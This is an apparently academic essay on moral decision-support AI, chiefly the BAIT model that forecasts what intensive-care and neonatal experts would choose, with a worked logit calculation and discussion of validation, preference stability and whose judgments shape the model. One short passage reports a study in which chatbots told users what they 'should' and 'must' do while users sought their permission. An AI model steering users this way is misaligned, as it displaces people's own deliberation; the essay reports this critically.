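# Whether AI that predicts moral judgments can become a moral standard for its users, and what that would do to deliberation

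## What moral decision-support AI is, and three ways it could become normative

Moral decision-support AI is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person facing a moral choice, but leaves the decision to them. Researchers have proposed it for law, the military, business and private life, but many prototypes deal with medical dilemmas.

One such system, from Amsterdam, is for intensive care doctors. A doctor whose patient is not improving must choose between continuing life support, continuing it for a trial week, and withdrawing it. She enters twelve facts about the patient, including age, frailty, the damage she expects to heart and lungs, and whether the patient or family might accept lasting physical disability. The system then estimates the share of her colleagues who would make a given choice, using a statistical model based on choices that 36 intensive care specialists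 and trainees made about invented cases. In an example from *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026), the system estimates that only 9% would continue life support. The other 91% includes both those who would choose the trial week and those who would withdraw life support.

Read as a description, such a percentage forecasts what the model's expert pool, the people whose choices went into it, would choose in this case. The method needs a specified choice situation, meaning a decision that recurs with the same options and the same list of relevant facts. The doctor therefore still has to consider much that the form has no field for, including the diagnosis, what the family said at the last meeting, and how the patient has changed since Monday. Thoral and colleagues mention all of these as limits of the tool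 and warn against using it to replace clinical judgement. Their study produced a working interface but did not follow any doctor using it at a bedside.

### What the systems are built from

Designers differ over where a system's moral content should come from. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use an existing division of these systems into three kinds. Top-down systems start from moral principles, bottom-up systems start from people's judgments of cases, and hybrids combine the two.

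JEREMY, a program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), is an almost purely top-down system. It applies the utilitarian rule that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. For each person an action affects, the user rates the expected pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2 and picks a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products, and selects the action with the highest total. An action that would very likely be somewhat unpleasant for one person (−1 × 0.8) and has a middling chance of delighting another (2 × 0.5) scores 0.2. Anderson and colleagues dropped this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. Emmeke Vierhout, in her 2024 philosophy master's dissertation, *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*,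 adds that a rule-based system's output carries weight only for people who already accept its rules.

Delphi, a bottom-up system, contains no such theory. Its makers trained a language model on 1.7 million "descriptive judgments on everyday situations" (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) that crowdworkers had supplied for earlier datasets. A user types in a situation and gets a verdict, such as "you shouldn't" for "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon". A model that learns from raw wording may predict quite well what people will condemn, but it may not reveal why. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider this especially serious in medicine, where lives are at stake and people deserve reasons.

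The Amsterdam tool uses behavioural artificial intelligence technology (BAIT), a method from the Dutch company Councyl and its academic partners. Doctors first name the facts they think matter, and the model then infers from their choices how much each fact counts. Vierhout classes this as a hybrid, which is a slightly generous label. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who propose a similar design for allocating donor kidneys, concede that "supervised bottom-up" may describe theirs more accurately. The same may be true of BAIT, because it contains a list of factors that doctors chose but no moral rule for combining them.

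Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea of a general-purpose adviser in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. The software would ask users for their moral principles and gather facts they lack the time or patience to find. It would then pick the option that best fits those principles, such as a restaurant for someone who cares about animals or the right bin for someone who cares about recycling. All its advice would be conditional, of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

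Hospital prototypes were narrower. In 2021 ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues used a single dilemma to introduce their method in *BAIT*, whether to operate on a very premature baby with a severe bowel disease (necrotizing enterocolitis) or give comfort care. Fifteen specialists at a hospital in Groningen had judged 35 invented cases. Meier, Hein and colleagues presented a more ambitious algorithm in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). It takes twenty inputs about almost any clinical case, organises them under principles of medical ethics such as doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy, and returns a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). Meier, Hein and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt at an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics, a successor to JEREMY. They did not count BAIT, perhaps because its makers had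 not presented it as giving ethical advice.

*Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a hospital test of BAIT. It compared BAIT's output with the actual decisions for 40 babies whom the Groningen hospital had already treated. The researchers set a percentage above which the output counted as advice to operate. With that cutoff, a model of the hospital's own specialists matched the actual decision in 85% of cases, and a nationwide model matched it in 80%. This is evidence that BAIT describes local practice fairly well, but not that it influences decisions, since its output played no part in these.

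### Forecasts of a group, forecasts of the user, and chatbots

BAIT predicts a group's judgments, but a different kind of tool would predict those of the person using it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. They propose training a model on that surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of invented conflicts and having it predict what the surgeon would conclude if not ignorant, confused or biased. They insist that the doctor "still has to decide", but agreement with the model would justify more confidence, and disagreement would be a reason to stop and think or to call someone.

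The group forecast rests on the authority of a surgeon's colleagues, and the personal forecast on her own. Disagreeing with colleagues is ordinary, but a surgeon who departs from an accurate personal forecast seems to disagree with what she herself would say when thinking more clearly, which is harder to dismiss. The personal forecast is also harder to check, because nobody can observe what she would have said without her errors.

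Some medical predictors estimate a patient's wishes rather than the judgments of the user or her peers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a language model, tuned on one patient's data, that would estimate what that patient would have wanted if they became incapacitated. Such a tool would inform the doctor about wishes she already has a recognised duty to consider.

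Chatbots lack most of this structure. Users can raise any question and supply any facts, and the advice they get is prose that isn't presented as the view of any particular group. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that developers and users increasingly deploy language models as artificial moral advisers, and *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) cites evidence that many people report following chatbots' advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, documents a pattern in which an assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating or careers, while users kept asking for permission and replied "you're right". A chatbot that talks this way is clearly giving advice, while it is less obvious whether BAIT gives its users any.

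### Why a forecast is not yet a reason

A descriptive statement reports how things are, while a prescriptive one states how somebody ought to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no "ought" follows from "is" statements alone. For example, nothing about whether to continue follows from "9% of intensive care doctors would continue". That conclusion needs another premise, such as that a doctor ought to do what most of her colleagues would do. This premise is itself prescriptive, so data about colleagues cannot establish it.

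The extra premise is explicit in one medical setting. In many countries, when an adult patient cannot decide, a relative must choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this rule into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the ethical choice is the one the patient would have made. The claim rests on respect for the patient's earlier autonomy, and colleagues have no comparable standing because the life in question is not theirs.

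They may instead have a professional standard. Thoral and colleagues point out that many medical societies and laws let that standard determine whether treatment is futile. If the standard is roughly what competent doctors do, a forecast of what they would do is evidence about it. The 9% therefore has some bearing on what ought to be done, although a profession can be wrong and 36 people in one city are a small sample of it.

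### Normative in effect, by expectation and by right

Such a forecast can be "normative" in three senses. It is *normative in effect* if users' judgments of what is right shift towards the output. It is *normative by expectation* if others expect users to follow the output and ask them to justify departures. It is *normative by right* if the output gives users a good reason to follow it. For the doctor with the 9% on her screen, any one of these could be true without the other two.

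Suppose she was inclined to continue, but after reading the figure she comes to feel that continuing would be wrong. Nobody knows that she consulted the tool. The form has no way to record that the patient's illness is one from which people recover unusually often. The figure has changed her judgment, although no one expected her to change it and the figure was not a good reason to do so.

Now suppose her department requires a written explanation from anyone who continues treatment when the forecast is below 10%. The forecast constrains her through this requirement, even though she still thinks, rightly, that this patient should have more time.

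Or suppose her colleagues' weighing of the facts is sound for this patient, while she, exhausted, has focused on his youth and hardly considered the state of his lungs. The low figure then gives her a good reason not to continue. But she is unimpressed and closes the window, and no colleague asks her why and no rule requires her to explain.

Writers on medical AI often treat the first two of these situations as one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, for instance, uses the term "effective decision influence" both when clinicians routinely defer to an output and when institutional processes make it hard to deviate from it. That may be good enough for predicting what happens to patients, but the two situations need different remedies. Changing the display might help a doctor whose judgment drifts toward the output, but it would not help one who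 has to fill in a form to deviate from it. Whether a doctor ought to follow the output is a separate question, which measuring influence cannot settle.

### "Would" and "should"

Ten Broeke and colleagues, who helped make BAIT, write that guidelines and protocols are more prescriptive and concern what the individual expert "should" do, while BAIT is more descriptive and concerns what the pool of experts "would" do, so the two can coexist. But they warn that misjudgments in the choice experiment might carry over into real decisions if the output unduly influenced doctors, and they call for research on use in practice. Thoral and colleagues likewise accept that BAIT may reinforce majority opinion, and suggest that showing a percentage instead of a course of action partly mitigates this.

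Vierhout doubts that users will keep "would" and "should" separate. She imagines an expert who reads that 90% of the expert pool would do A. She argues that the pool will have chosen with the guidelines in mind, since expertise includes knowing how to apply guidelines and when to depart from them. The forecast of what experts would do therefore already reflects judgments about what they should do. Because the reader is also an expert, she infers that she would most likely do A herself, and can then easily conclude that she should.

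The last step is logically invalid because, as Hume argued, an "ought" does not follow from an "is" alone. It is quite plausible as a prediction about tired professionals, which is mostly how Vierhout presents it. She writes that the output "may likely be considered as normative", depending on the model's accuracy, but she reports no experiment. Her description of the pool also flatters BAIT somewhat, because she assumes the pool's members familiarise themselves with all the facts, whereas the specialists in Groningen judged from fourteen factors on a form without seeing a baby.

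Still, the method helps her case in one respect, because the Groningen specialists were choosing what to recommend to the parents, not saying what they would do in private. A figure of 18% in favour of surgery therefore describes judgments about what should be done. By 2025, Verhoeven and colleagues were describing the output as the percentage of experts who "advise" an operation.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make a stronger version of the objection to Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argue that a moral judgment is inherently a prescription, so a model that generates moral judgments is normative whatever its makers call it. This seems right about Delphi, which gave answers like "you shouldn't" without attributing them to anyone. The argument is less convincing for a display that shows what percentage of a specified group holds a view, because it can report the view without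 endorsing it, as an opinion poll can with support for a law.

BAIT's makers and Vierhout can both be right, because the makers are talking about the content of the output and Vierhout about how users receive it. A statement can be descriptive in content and normative in effect. The two positions conflict only if the makers rely on the descriptive content to keep users' judgments independent. The remark about showing a percentage comes close to doing so, and experiments are needed to find out whether showing one keeps those judgments independent.

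### Moral deliberation

Vierhout worries more about moral deliberation, the practice that surrounds the verdict. It consists of noticing what matters in a case, weighing it, exchanging reasons with others, and answering for the decision. This definition is broader than the usual one in psychology. James Rest's 1986 model, which Poszler and Lange (2024) use in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, has four steps that a person can complete alone: recognising a moral issue, reasoning about it, resolving to put moral concerns first, and acting.

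Verhoeven and colleagues describe how doctors make decisions about very sick babies. The neonatologist, the surgeon and often the anaesthetist meet and ask whether each option is ethically forbidden, permissible or obligatory. If surgery and comfort care are both permissible, they offer the parents the choice. A doctor may raise something nobody else noticed, or change her mind when a colleague objects. Afterwards she has to be able to explain the team's advice to the parents.

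## How experts' choices are turned into a percentage

The percentage on the Amsterdam doctor's screen comes from a discrete choice model. Economists developed such models to forecast what consumers or patients would choose, and ten Broeke and colleagues adapted them to forecast what experts would recommend. The Amsterdam study by Thoral and colleagues includes all the numbers needed to repeat the calculation by hand.

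### From a list of facts to 900 choices

Six intensive care doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals met several times with two specialists in choice experiments and listed the facts they thought would influence the decision. They settled on twelve attributes with two to four levels each. Age, for example, can be 40, 55, 70 or 85, and suffering can be limited or severe.

Those levels can be combined into 124,416 different patients, far more than anyone could judge. The researchers ruled out medically implausible combinations and used a program to compose a small, informative set of vignettes, short invented cases for the doctors to decide. The program balances the levels and keeps the attributes from varying together. If every old patient were also frail, nobody could tell whether the doctors had responded to age or frailty.

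In a pilot with 23 doctors, each vignette was a short narrative. In response to the doctors' feedback, the researchers replaced the narratives with a form that lists the facts one by one. The form is clearer, but it leaves the doctor less moral deliberation to do, because the facts that matter in the case have already been picked out.

Between December 2023 and April 2024 the researchers invited 75 doctors to the final experiment, and 36 completed it. Those 36 chose one of the three options for each of 25 invented patients, making 900 choices in total.

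### From choices to weights

Thoral and colleagues fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard discrete choice model for decisions with more than two options. It gives each option a score, which economists call its utility (U):

U(option) = constant + sum of (weight × level)

The level is a whole number that stands for the patient's state. Age 40 counts as 0, 55 as 1, 70 as 2 and 85 as 3. The weight is how much the score changes when the level goes up by one. Continuing and the trial week each have their own constant and twelve weights. Withdrawal has a score of 0 for every patient. Any one option can serve as the zero point, because only the differences between scores affect the prediction.

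A second formula converts the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = exp(U of that option) ÷ sum of exp(U) over all options

The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, and the division makes the three probabilities add up to 100%.

To find the weights, a program starts with a guess and calculates how probable the doctors' 900 actual choices would be if the guess were right. It then adjusts the weights until the choices, taken together, are as probable as it can make them. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

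Doctors never have to state how much age matters to them. Ten Broeke and colleagues see this as an advantage over systems built from explicit rules, since people find it very hard to explain their decisions, especially moral ones. The drawback, which Thoral and colleagues accept, is that their method cannot show why the doctors considered a criterion relevant. The weight of −1.85 that age carries against continuing might reflect the poorer chances of older patients, or a belief that someone of 85 has already had a fair share of life. A colleague could accept the first reason and reject the second, but could not tell from the weight which one influenced the doctors.

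### One patient, worked through

Consider an invented patient of 70 with a frailty score of 3–4, who before this admission could expect to live another one to five years. The patient is suffering severely, is not improving, and would probably need a couple of months more in intensive care. Afterwards the doctor expects mild heart failure (class II of four on the New York Heart Association scale), moderate lung and neurological impairment, and no kidney or gut impairment. Future physical disability is possibly acceptable to the patient or family. With the published weights for all participants, the scores are:

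| Fact about the patient | Level | Continue | Trial week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Further stay of a couple of months | 1 | −0.059 | −0.076 |
| No improvement | 1 | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Age 70 | 2 | 2 × −1.850 = −3.700 | 2 × −0.971 = −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy 1–5 years | 1 | +0.487 | +0.341 |
| Severe suffering | 1 | −1.140 | −0.391 |
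| Heart failure, class II | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung impairment | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Moderate neurological impairment | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| No kidney impairment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No gut impairment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disability possibly acceptable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (U)** | | **0.159** | **0.571** |

"No improvement" raises both scores because the only other entry on the form is "deterioration".

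Now make the patient 85 and leave everything else alone. Age goes up by one level, so continuing loses a further 1.850 and the trial week a further 0.971. The second formula then gives these shares:

| Option | U at 70 | exp(U) | Share | U at 85 | exp(U) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.159 | 1.17 | 29.7% | −1.691 | 0.18 | 9.9% |
| Trial week | 0.571 | 1.77 | 44.9% | −0.400 | 0.67 | 36.1% |
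| Withdraw | 0 | 1.00 | 25.4% | 0 | 1.00 | 53.9% |
| Sum of exp(U) | | 3.94 | | | 1.85 | |

At 70, the model predicts that about 30% of colleagues would continue, 45% would try another week and 25% would withdraw. At 85, it predicts about 10%, 36% and 54%. The 10% who would continue is close to the 9% on the example screen. A doctor who saw only that figure might conclude that her colleagues had given up on the patient, even though the model predicts that 46% of them would not yet withdraw.

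The same weight changes the percentage by different amounts for different patients. For the healthiest patient the form allows, raising the age from 40 to 55 lowers the predicted share for continuing only from 99.3% to 98.3%, while the same increase lowers it by about 20 points for the patient above. A weight has the most effect when the scores are close, which is also when a doctor is most likely to want help. The largest single change on the form comes from the patient's or family's view of disability. If the 70-year-old would most likely find disability unacceptable, the forecast becomes about 3% for continuing, 20% for the trial week and 77% for withdrawal.

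All this assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, so that going from 70 to 85 counts as much as going from 40 to 55. Thoral and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating a separate weight for each level. They found uneven steps for age, life expectancy, lung impairment and kidney impairment, but kept the even spacing because it is simpler and easier to interpret. The drop from 30% to 10% may therefore be too large or too small. The steps in the Groningen model for premature babies were very uneven. Going from 24 to 26 weeks of gestation added 1.66 to the score for surgery, and going from 26 to 28 weeks added only 0.20.

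### What "good fit" means

Thoral and colleagues describe their model's fit as good. They base this on the log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices doctors made. Guessing would give each of the three options a probability of one third, so the log-likelihood for 900 choices would be 900 × ln(1/3) = −989. The fitted model reaches −716. Dividing by 900 and undoing the logarithm gives exp(−716/900) = 0.45, so the model gave the chosen option a probability of about 45% on (geometric) average, against 33% for guessing. The published index of fit, an adjusted McFadden's ρ² of 0.25, expresses the improvement from −989 to −716 as a proportion of 989, with a small deduction for the 26 numbers that the researchers estimated.

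An average of 45% doesn't show that the percentages are wrong, because the log-likelihood depends on both the quality of the model and how much the doctors disagree. If the doctors split 30/45/25 over the 70-year-old, even a perfect forecast of that split would score only about 34% on the same measure, because it doesn't specify which doctor will choose which option.

A more direct check compares predicted shares with observed ones. Ten Broeke and colleagues did this for their 15 experts in Groningen and found an average gap of 4.5 percentage points, less than one expert's vote. However, they tested the model on the same 35 cases they had used to estimate its 22 numbers, and a model with that many estimated numbers will match those cases better than it matches new ones. Thoral and colleagues report no test on new cases.

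### Forty real newborns

To compare their models with real decisions about premature babies, Verhoeven and colleagues selected 40 babies from ten years of Groningen records: 20 who had received comfort care and the 20 most recent of the 71 who had had surgery. Four senior doctors used the files to fill in the 14 attributes for each baby. The researchers then ran two models, one based on the choices of 17 experts at the hospital and the other on those of all 62 experts nationwide who had taken part in the choice experiment.

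Both models predicted more expert support for surgery for the babies who had had it than for those who had received comfort care. In the local model, the median predicted share of experts advising surgery was 95% for the surgery babies and 46% for the comfort care babies. In the national model, the figures were 97% and 68%. The local model's 85% agreement amounts to 34 of the 40 babies, and the national model's 80% amounts to 32. Random guessing would be right for about 20.

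These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The researchers chose the cut-offs for advising surgery, 76% and 89%, using the same 40 babies they then used to measure agreement. The doctors who filled in the forms could also know how each baby had fared, and Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the doctors' ratings. With so few babies, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

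Even if the model reproduces the hospital's decisions quite well, that doesn't settle whether its output is morally right. Nine babies received a different treatment from the one that at least one model recommended. Three of them had surgery, as their parents wanted, although both models recommended comfort care. Two of the three died. The third had normal cognitive development at age two, with minor behavioural difficulties. One could say that the models were right about the two who died, or that the parents were right to ask for a chance at survival, since one child did survive. We can't tell from the records which view is correct, because a death after surgery doesn't prove that operating was wrong, and nobody can know how the babies who received comfort care would have fared with surgery.

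Verhoeven and colleagues accept that they have no gold standard, and that a mismatch between the model and a decision might be a reason to re-examine the decision instead of the model. A decision that matches the model might also need re-examining. In the choice experiment, the Groningen experts advised surgery in 53% of cases and the other Dutch experts in 62%. The local model may have scored better partly because it reproduced the local reluctance to operate, which would raise its measured accuracy even if that reluctance were a mistake.

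### Invented patients at a single moment

Researchers have long worried that people may not do in life what they choose in a choice experiment. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) compared parents' stated and actual choices about vaccinating a newborn. They noted that there was still little evidence that such experiments predict behaviour. Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, De Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019) gave 2,400 people choice experiments on flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening. Their models correctly predicted what the group as a whole chose, provided that the models allowed for differences in what people valued and in how consistently they chose.

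The Amsterdam model does not meet that condition, because it uses one set of weights for all 36 doctors, as if they were a single doctor with some randomness. This seems to hide differences between them, since frailty has a weight of −0.70 against continuing in the separate model for specialists and −3.08 in the one for trainees. Deciding on one's own flu jab is also very different from withdrawing a stranger's life support, so good prediction of the first is weak evidence about the second.

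An invented patient's recent history is also reduced to "no improvement" or "deterioration". In a real unit, as Thoral and colleagues point out, doctors keep reassessing how the patient responds to treatment, and these later evaluations often matter as much as the first. The trial week exists so that doctors can learn more before making a choice that cannot be reversed, but the model can only score it as a third option. The doctor can fill in the form again when the week is over, but the new forecast will still use only one of those two descriptions for the patient's recent history.

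Facts the model leaves out can settle a case. One newborn in Groningen had a good brain scan and parents who favoured surgery, and the local model predicted that 86.5% of experts would advise operating. The doctors chose comfort care because the baby weighed under 500 grams, had a severe infection that continued despite the broadest antibiotics, and had a shortage of blood platelets that transfusions did not correct. The form had a field for complications before the bowel disease, but the model gave it too little weight to reflect complications this extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that this was one extreme case among 40. The percentage looks equally precise for ordinary and exceptional patients, so the user has to recognise the exceptions herself.

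### The same question on another day

In a choice experiment, each person usually answers each question once. If people would answer differently a week later, it is less clear what the model has captured.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how often people change their answer to the same moral question. They asked members of the public which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session with the layout shuffled. The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. They almost never changed their answer on three lopsided pairs, but on three controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

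People changed their answers most often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, so the changes seem to come from close calls. Carelessness is not an obvious explanation, because on the controversial pairs the inconsistent answers took longer than the consistent ones. This complicates the method, because designers of choice experiments seek out close calls, which reveal the most about how a person weighs the patients' features.

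Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. Some disagreement would arise even if nobody changed their mind, because each session has only 60 answers, but models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error still agreed on about 88% of pairs.

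A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and they changed their answers to repeated kidney questions 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. One type of model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Many participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and keep those that came from clearer priorities, but as Keswani and colleagues say, choices alone do not show the cause.

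All these participants were laypeople deciding about hypothetical patients, and experienced doctors might be more consistent. Instability also affects a forecast about a group less than a model of one person, because random changes in different people's choices partly cancel out. It is therefore a bigger problem for the personal model that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose for the transplant surgeon than for the Amsterdam tool.

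It does, however, affect what the Amsterdam percentage means. A prediction that 45% would choose a trial week could mean that 45% of the doctors would choose it every time, or that every doctor would choose it 45% of the time. A user should probably react differently in each case. In the first, her profession is divided, and she might ask colleagues on each side for their reasons. In the second, nobody has a settled view for her to learn from. The truth is probably a mixture, as it was for one of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney pairs, where the answers split 53 to 47 although individuals were about 86% consistent. The Amsterdam doctors judged their cases in a single experiment, so she cannot work out the mixture from the published results.

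### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

Another way to test the model is to ask people how they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between kidney patients. Much of the reasoning they heard did not look like adding up weights.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise adjusted the scale of an attribute. One treated having children as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether there is one child or two. Some gave special importance to time on the waiting list once it reached about five years, since they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others made one attribute depend on another, so that dependents counted only if they were young. Several dismissed small differences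 and then based their decision on one attribute.

A sum with evenly spaced levels cannot represent any of these rules exactly, because it makes a second child count as much as the first, whoever the patient is. Ten Broeke and colleagues allow for separate weights per level and extra weights on particular combinations of facts, which can fix some of this within the method. But each added weight must be estimated from the same few hundred choices, and it makes the display harder to read. The Amsterdam researchers had evidence that the steps were uneven and still chose the simpler model.

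A model can also predict people's choices well without copying their reasoning. Boerstler and colleagues found that their model fitted no better when they added the patients' actual values to the differences between patients, which suggests that some of these subtleties matter little for prediction. When Keswani and colleagues showed their interviewees five descriptions of decision strategies, many picked the one about assigning weights as closest to their own, though they could not say what the weights were. A choice model is good at estimating weights that people cannot state. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence against treating the weights as the experts' reasons than against using them to predict choices.

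No set of weights can represent a person who changes her mind while explaining herself, as four of the 20 participants did. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but while comparing two patients began to see the hours as a sign of the quality of life after the transplant, and took them into account. In a choice experiment, that change would only make the answers look inconsistent, whereas colleagues in a meeting could ask about it and perhaps learn from it.

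### Delphi's route through language

Delphi, the language model trained on crowdworkers' judgments, doesn't rely on a fixed list of attributes, so a detail can matter even if no designer thought of it. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the examples that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

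This figure does not show that Delphi predicts moral judgments twice as well as the Amsterdam model, which scored 45%. The Amsterdam figure is an average probability over three options, while Delphi's is a rate of correct answers after the researchers had merged "good" and "okay" into one class. The cases differ even more. Delphi's data include many situations that hardly anyone disputes, such as helping a friend, while choice experiments use cases selected to force a trade-off. Talat and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a representative sample of moral situations. The Amsterdam form does define its range of patients, so one could draw new patients from that range and test the model on them. Delphi's high accuracy on held-out examples is only weak evidence of how well it would predict judgments about kinds of situations that the crowdworkers never judged.

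Delphi's answer also contains less information about the people behind it, because it is a single verdict that doesn't show whether nearly all of its mostly white, educated American crowdworkers would agree or just over half. Jiang and colleagues call their system descriptive and write that it "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for everyday ethical decisions.

One of their own tests shows how hard it is to separate description from prescription in such data. They gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, and with about 6% of those concerning rich or poor people. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have the right, the overall error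 fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both how the world treats people and how crowdworkers think it should treat them, and a small change in a user's wording can determine which of the two she gets.

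## The value choices made in building the model

The people who build the model settle several moral questions for its users before anyone enters a case. They decide whose judgments to collect, which facts to show those people, how to record the facts, and how to combine conflicting answers. They usually give technical reasons, such as sample size or ease of reading, but the decisions still affect which patients the model favours.

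### Whose judgments count

Verhoeven and colleagues ran two models on the same babies, and the results show how much the expert pool matters. For the babies who had received comfort care, the median forecast of support for surgery was 46.1% with the 17 Groningen experts and 67.5% with all 62 Dutch experts, a gap that would be fairly surprising by chance alone (P = 0.040). For the babies who had surgery, the two medians were so close that chance could easily explain the difference. The choice of pool therefore seems to matter most for the babies whose treatment is most in doubt. Because the national pool includes the Groningen experts, a model of only the other 45 would probably have differed even more from the Groningen model.

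There are reasons to use either pool. The Groningen team will treat the baby, and it knows its own results and what care it can offer afterwards. But if its members are simply more pessimistic than doctors elsewhere, a local model will present their pessimism to them as expert opinion. The two models also give the facts different weights. Birth weight and gestational age account for 28% of the total possible effect in the local model and 22% in the national one, while the brain scan accounts for 16% and 20%. A very small baby with a good scan should therefore tend to get a more favourable prediction from the national model.

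The Amsterdam pool combined 26 specialists with 10 trainees, and the two groups' weights differed significantly overall. For the invented 70-year-old, the forecast for withdrawal was 25% from the combined model, 31% from the specialists' model and 10% from the trainees' model. About 80% of the trainees would choose the trial week, compared with 40% of the specialists. The trainees' figures are rough because they rest on 250 choices by ten people. Still, someone had to decide whether to count the trainees, who have less experience but have also had less time to pick up a department's habits.

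The pool included no nurses, patients or families. *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care* (Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of the difference they might make. Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues asked 233 doctors and 747 nurses in 13 Australian units when they would want treatment stopped if they were the patient, and compared the answers with an earlier survey of 984 members of the public. Thoral and colleagues cite this work as showing that the public is more likely to choose withdrawal, but that is true only when the prognosis is good. As the prognosis gets worse, staff become more likely than the public to choose it. Raising the risk of ending up in residential care from 20% to 80% multiplied the staff's odds of choosing to stop treatment by about six and the public's by about two.

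Doctors and nurses gave similar answers, although the prospect of longer treatment mattered more to nurses. If Dutch staff resemble Australian staff, adding nurses to the Amsterdam pool might change the forecast less than adding the public would.

The wording of the question matters too. In 23% of the doctors' answers and 27% of the nurses', the respondent expected the unit to continue aggressive treatment that they would not want for themselves. A designer who asked doctors what they would want for themselves, instead of what they would do for a patient, would probably get a model that favoured stopping treatment more often.

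Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue for including the public because its moral concerns may be valid even where experts do not share them, and because it pays for public hospitals. The argument about payment is weaker for a single patient's life support than for donor kidneys, which are so scarce that giving one to a patient means another goes without. In decisions about life support, the patient has a much better claim to be heard than the taxpayer or the doctor's colleagues.

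### Which facts and options the form includes

The form for premature babies includes the baby's sex, the parents' preferences and the "estimated parental capacities" for looking after a survivor, which a doctor rates as weak, intermediate or good. That rating accounts for only 0.9% of the total possible effect in the local model and 2.1% in the national one. But including it means accepting that a baby's chance of surgery may depend slightly on what doctors think of the parents. There can be a decent reason for this, since survivors may need years of demanding care. Yet doctors form their impression during a crisis, and they may give low ratings to parents who are poor or speak little Dutch. The designers could instead have asked what help the family would get, so that doctors would assess the available services rather than the parents.

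Sex accounts for only 1 to 2% of the possible effect. The vast majority of participants in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's survey said gender should not influence who gets a kidney. Doctors treating newborns may see sex as relevant, because premature boys tend to fare worse than girls. A designer then has to decide whether a model may use a fact that people would normally exclude when it helps predict survival.

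The Amsterdam researchers left out staffing, bed shortages, local policy, culture, religion and doctors' experience of litigation. They acknowledge that all of these influence real decisions, but explain that they vary greatly between settings and are difficult to standardise. The omissions differ morally. Leaving out bed shortages may make the forecast morally better, since most people would not want a patient to lose a chance of recovery because the unit was full. But a forecast that ignores religion can misrepresent a patient whose faith forbids withdrawing treatment, because the form has no other place for that objection.

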